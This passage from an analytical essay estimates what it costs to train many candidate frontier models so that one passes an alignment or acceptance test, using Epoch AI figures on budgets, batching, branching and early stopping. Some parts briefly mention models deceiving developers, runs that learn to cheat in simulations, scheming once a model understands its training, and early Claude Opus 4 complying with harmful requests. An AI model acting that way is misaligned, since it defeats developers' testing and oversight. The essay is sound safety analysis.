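| All 29 at once | $11.9 billion | 5 months | 5 months | 1.8 million |
| Batches of 10, at most 3 | $6.0 billion | 7 months | 15 months | 630,000 |
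| Batches of 5, at most 6 | $4.8 billion | 12 months | 30 months | 320,000 |
| One at a time, at most 29 | $3.9 billion | 4 years | 12 years | 63,000 |

Training in batches is a good compromise. Batches of five cost about a quarter more than training one model at a time and take a quarter as long. Training all the models at once may not be possible, because it needs more chips than the largest known data center contains. That data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The runs could be spread across several data centers, but even OpenAI might not have enough capacity to spare. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100s, and serving users took up roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year.

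An imperfect test changes both the cost of getting a model that passes and the chance that the model is aligned. With MacDermott's single test, getting the first pass takes 5.6 runs on average, which would cost $2.3 billion and take 28 months, and the model would be aligned only half the time. Requiring a pass on two independent tests raises the chance of alignment to 90%, but the average cost doubles to about $4.6 billion, even if the second test is free, and the wait grows to more than four and a half years.

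Few developers would wait that long, since the first models in the sequence would be obsolete before the last ones were trained. Epoch AI argues for a similar reason that single runs longer than about nine months are probably wasteful, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. Training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, give or take two years.

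The same progress makes later attempts cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three, and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing. Together these would reduce the cost of a $400 million run to about $100 million after a year. But most of that saving comes from new algorithms, and a training recipe that uses them may have a different success rate.

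### Frontier runs in 2026

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had one of the largest training runs with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but the estimate depends on xAI's statements, which were often vague.

Estimates of what a frontier run costs in late 2026 are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing by 3.5 times a year. If that trend has held since Grok 4, one frontier run now costs nearly $3 billion, five cost about $14 billion, and 29 cost more than $80 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion in 2026 on all its computing, including serving users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year. Either company could probably afford a few full-scale repeats if it gave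 up other things, but not 29.

### How many repeats a research budget could buy

The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on making a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with total research and development computing at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models it never released.

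The last three columns of this table are calculated from those shares. They show how many times the company could have paid for its final runs with its whole research budget, the success rate at which that many runs would be enough for δ = 5%, and how much the budget would have grown if the company had trained every released model five times.

| Company | R&D computing | Share on final runs | Sets of final runs the budget could buy | Success rate needed | Budget with five runs of each model |
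|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 | 26% | 1.4 times |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 | 31% | 1.5 times |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 | 53% | 1.9 times |

No company could spend its whole research budget on repeats, because it needs experiments to find a recipe that works, so the last column is more useful. Running a recipe again costs much less than developing it. Training five candidates for each model it released would have increased OpenAI's spending on research computing by about 40%, and training 29 would have multiplied it by 3.7.

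These figures are rough. OpenAI's come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. OpenAI's final runs cover several models, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, so a company that wanted candidates for only one model could afford more of them. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is an estimate for one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

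Denain and Wu also point out that they counted dollars, not calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money.

Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. If the pattern holds, a follower with a proven recipe is better placed to train several candidates than the company that discovered the recipe, at least relative to its budget.

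Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which took the figure from press reports and calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. That amount would have paid for about eight training runs the size of Grok 4's.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer who can't spend more could divide the computing for one large run equally among n smaller ones. Each model then gets 1/n of the computing, so it resembles a frontier model from some time ago. If the computing used for frontier runs grows by a factor g each year, the lag in years is

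ln n / ln g

Epoch AI puts g at about 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If g is 5, each of five equal runs is one year behind in computing, and each of 29 is about two years behind. Across that interval, the lag for 29 runs ranges from 1.9 to 2.4 years.

This overstates how far behind the models would be in ability, because they would still benefit from the latest algorithms. If better algorithms are worth a further factor of three each year, the computing behind frontier models is in effect growing fifteenfold, and the lags shrink:

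| Number of equal runs | Lag in computing | Lag allowing for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 1.0 years | 7 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| 29 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 59 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

The second column of lags assumes that new algorithms help small runs as much as large ones, which may be too generous.

How much the lag matters depends on the acceptability criterion. Splitting the budget could reduce p to zero if the criterion is a level of accuracy that only the largest models reach. If the criterion is alignment, a smaller model might have a better chance, since it is less likely to be able to deceive its developers and is easier to test if it tries. But a company that splits its budget while its competitors put everything into one run will be selling a weaker model than theirs.

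### Branching from one pretrained model

Candidates don't all need their own pretraining. If pretraining costs A and each round of post-training costs B, then m post-training branches from one pretrained model cost

A + m(B + T)

Suppose post-training accounts for $40 million of the $400 million run. Twenty-nine branches then cost $1.8 billion instead of $11.9 billion. Epoch AI's cost estimate for OpenAI's first reasoning models assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the base model, a range that includes $40 million on top of $360 million. More elaborate post-training reduces the saving. If it makes up half the cost of a run, 29 branches cost $6.3 billion.

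The branches also share any flaw in the base model, so the developer may need more than one pretraining run. Let u be the probability that a pretraining run gives a usable base model, meaning one that can lead to an acceptable candidate at all. Let v be the probability that a branch from a usable base model is acceptable. A single complete run then succeeds with probability p = uv. If the developer does k pretraining runs and trains m branches from each, they all fail with probability

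[1 − u(1 − (1 − v)^m)]^k

and cost k[A + m(B + T)] in total. In every row of the next table p is 10%, but the best plan for δ = 5% depends heavily on which stage the failures come from.

| Usable base models (u) | Acceptable branches (v) | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1 pretraining run, 29 branches | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | 20% | 6 pretraining runs, 7 branches each | $4.3 billion |
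| 20% | 50% | 16 pretraining runs, 3 branches each | $8.2 billion |
| 10% | 100% | 29 pretraining runs, 1 branch each | $11.9 billion |

With only one pretraining run, the chance of failure can't fall below 1 − u, however many branches the developer adds. The first row is probably too optimistic for safety criteria, because Chang and colleagues traced more of the chance variation in unsafe answers to pretraining than to the post-training seed. Even so, training a few branches from each base model is nearly always sensible. In the third row, making three branches per base model instead of one saves almost $4 billion.

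### Stopping weak runs early

Another way to save compute is to stop unpromising runs early. Successive halving, a method developed to find good training settings, starts many runs and trains each of them briefly. It then drops the worse half, trains the rest until they have had twice as much training, and repeats this until one is left. With 32 runs, the first round trains each for 1/32 of the full length, which takes as much compute as one complete run. Each of the five later rounds takes half as much, provided that the surviving runs resume from where they paused. The total is 3.5 complete runs' worth of compute instead of 32.

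Stopping weak runs early can discard a slow starter that might have become the best model. Since nobody knows beforehand how early is safe, a related method called Hyperband tries several schedules. In a typical setup, one schedule starts 81 runs and drops two thirds of them after 1/81 of the full length. At the other extreme, a schedule starts only five runs and lets them all finish.

To see how much depends on the early signs, suppose the developer checks each run after a fraction e of its length. The check keeps a share a of the runs that would end in acceptable candidates and a share b of the others. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the average cost of getting one acceptable candidate, measured in complete runs, is

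[e + (1 − e)(pa + (1 − p)b)] / (pa)

With p at 10% and no early check, getting an acceptable model takes the compute of 10 full runs on average. A check one tenth of the way through that keeps 80% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones reduces this to 4.2. If the check is no better than a coin toss, the figure rises to 11, because the developer discards some good runs after training the first tenth of them. If good runs tend to look worse at that stage, and the check keeps only 20% of them but 50% of the bad ones, it rises to 26.

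Early stopping makes most sense for failures that show up in ordinary scores, such as a detector that is still guessing at random halfway through training. Whether it would work for alignment is much less clear. In some of Geodesic's simulations, the first few steps decided which behaviour won, which favours early stopping. In others, many runs learned to work honestly first but ended up cheating, so an early check would have kept the wrong runs or given the developer no useful information. A model also has to understand something about its own training before it can scheme, and it may look fine until then.

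### Small trials and better recipes

The developer can start with small runs instead of stopping large ones. If a small version of the recipe costs a thousandth as much as the full run, 59 trials add only 6% to the cost of one full run and give a decent estimate of the success rate at that size. But the estimate may not carry over to a larger model. In Jordan's experiments, BERT-base was stable but BERT-large was not.

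Trials at the scale of an earlier frontier model would be more convincing, and they are becoming feasible. Lee (2025), in an analysis for Epoch AI, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of the original GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. That is more than the 59 runs needed to vouch for a recipe at that scale. It is unclear whether any developer would give up its best data center for this.

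The developer can use what it learns from such trials to improve the recipe, which is often a better use of money than training extra candidates. Raising p from 10% to 50% cuts the number of runs for δ = 5% from 29 to 5. At $410 million per candidate, that saves $9.8 billion, so research that achieves this increase is worth funding if it costs less than that. A developer who trains one candidate at a time would need two runs on average instead of ten, saving about $3.3 billion and 40 months.

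The savings are largest when p is small. Raising p from 10% to 11% saves three runs out of 29, or $1.2 billion, but raising it from 50% to 51% saves none. A better training recipe also helps with the next model, whereas most of the extra candidates are discarded.

For alignment, a developer would see only that more candidates were passing the acceptance test, so they couldn't be sure that p had risen or that these savings were real.

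### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how many candidates they train or discard. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely say how they divide their computing, and part of the research spending in their comparison went to models that were never released. Some of these may have been complete candidates that failed a test, and others may have been experiments that nobody meant to release.

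The documents that accompany new models mention snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so they count as one candidate here. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several with that training removed, and the final release candidate. Its stated aim was to track how dangerous abilities developed during training, not to pick the best snapshot.

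Choosing the best of several snapshots from one run would be a weak form of selection. The snapshots have the same pretraining and much of the same post-training, so they are likely to share any flaws from those stages.

The process Anthropic has described looks more like repair. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when given certain instructions. Anthropic reported that multiple rounds of training improvements had largely resolved these problems. Such rounds could include returning to an earlier snapshot, as in the company's 2025 plan to rewind fine-tuning when an audit finds misalignment. If the same tests guide every round, passing them at the end is weaker evidence than if the model had never been adjusted to them.

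Outsiders would learn a lot from a count of failed attempts. When the success rate is uncertain, a model that passes after ten failures deserves less trust than one that passes the first time, but someone who saw only the two models' test results might trust them equally.
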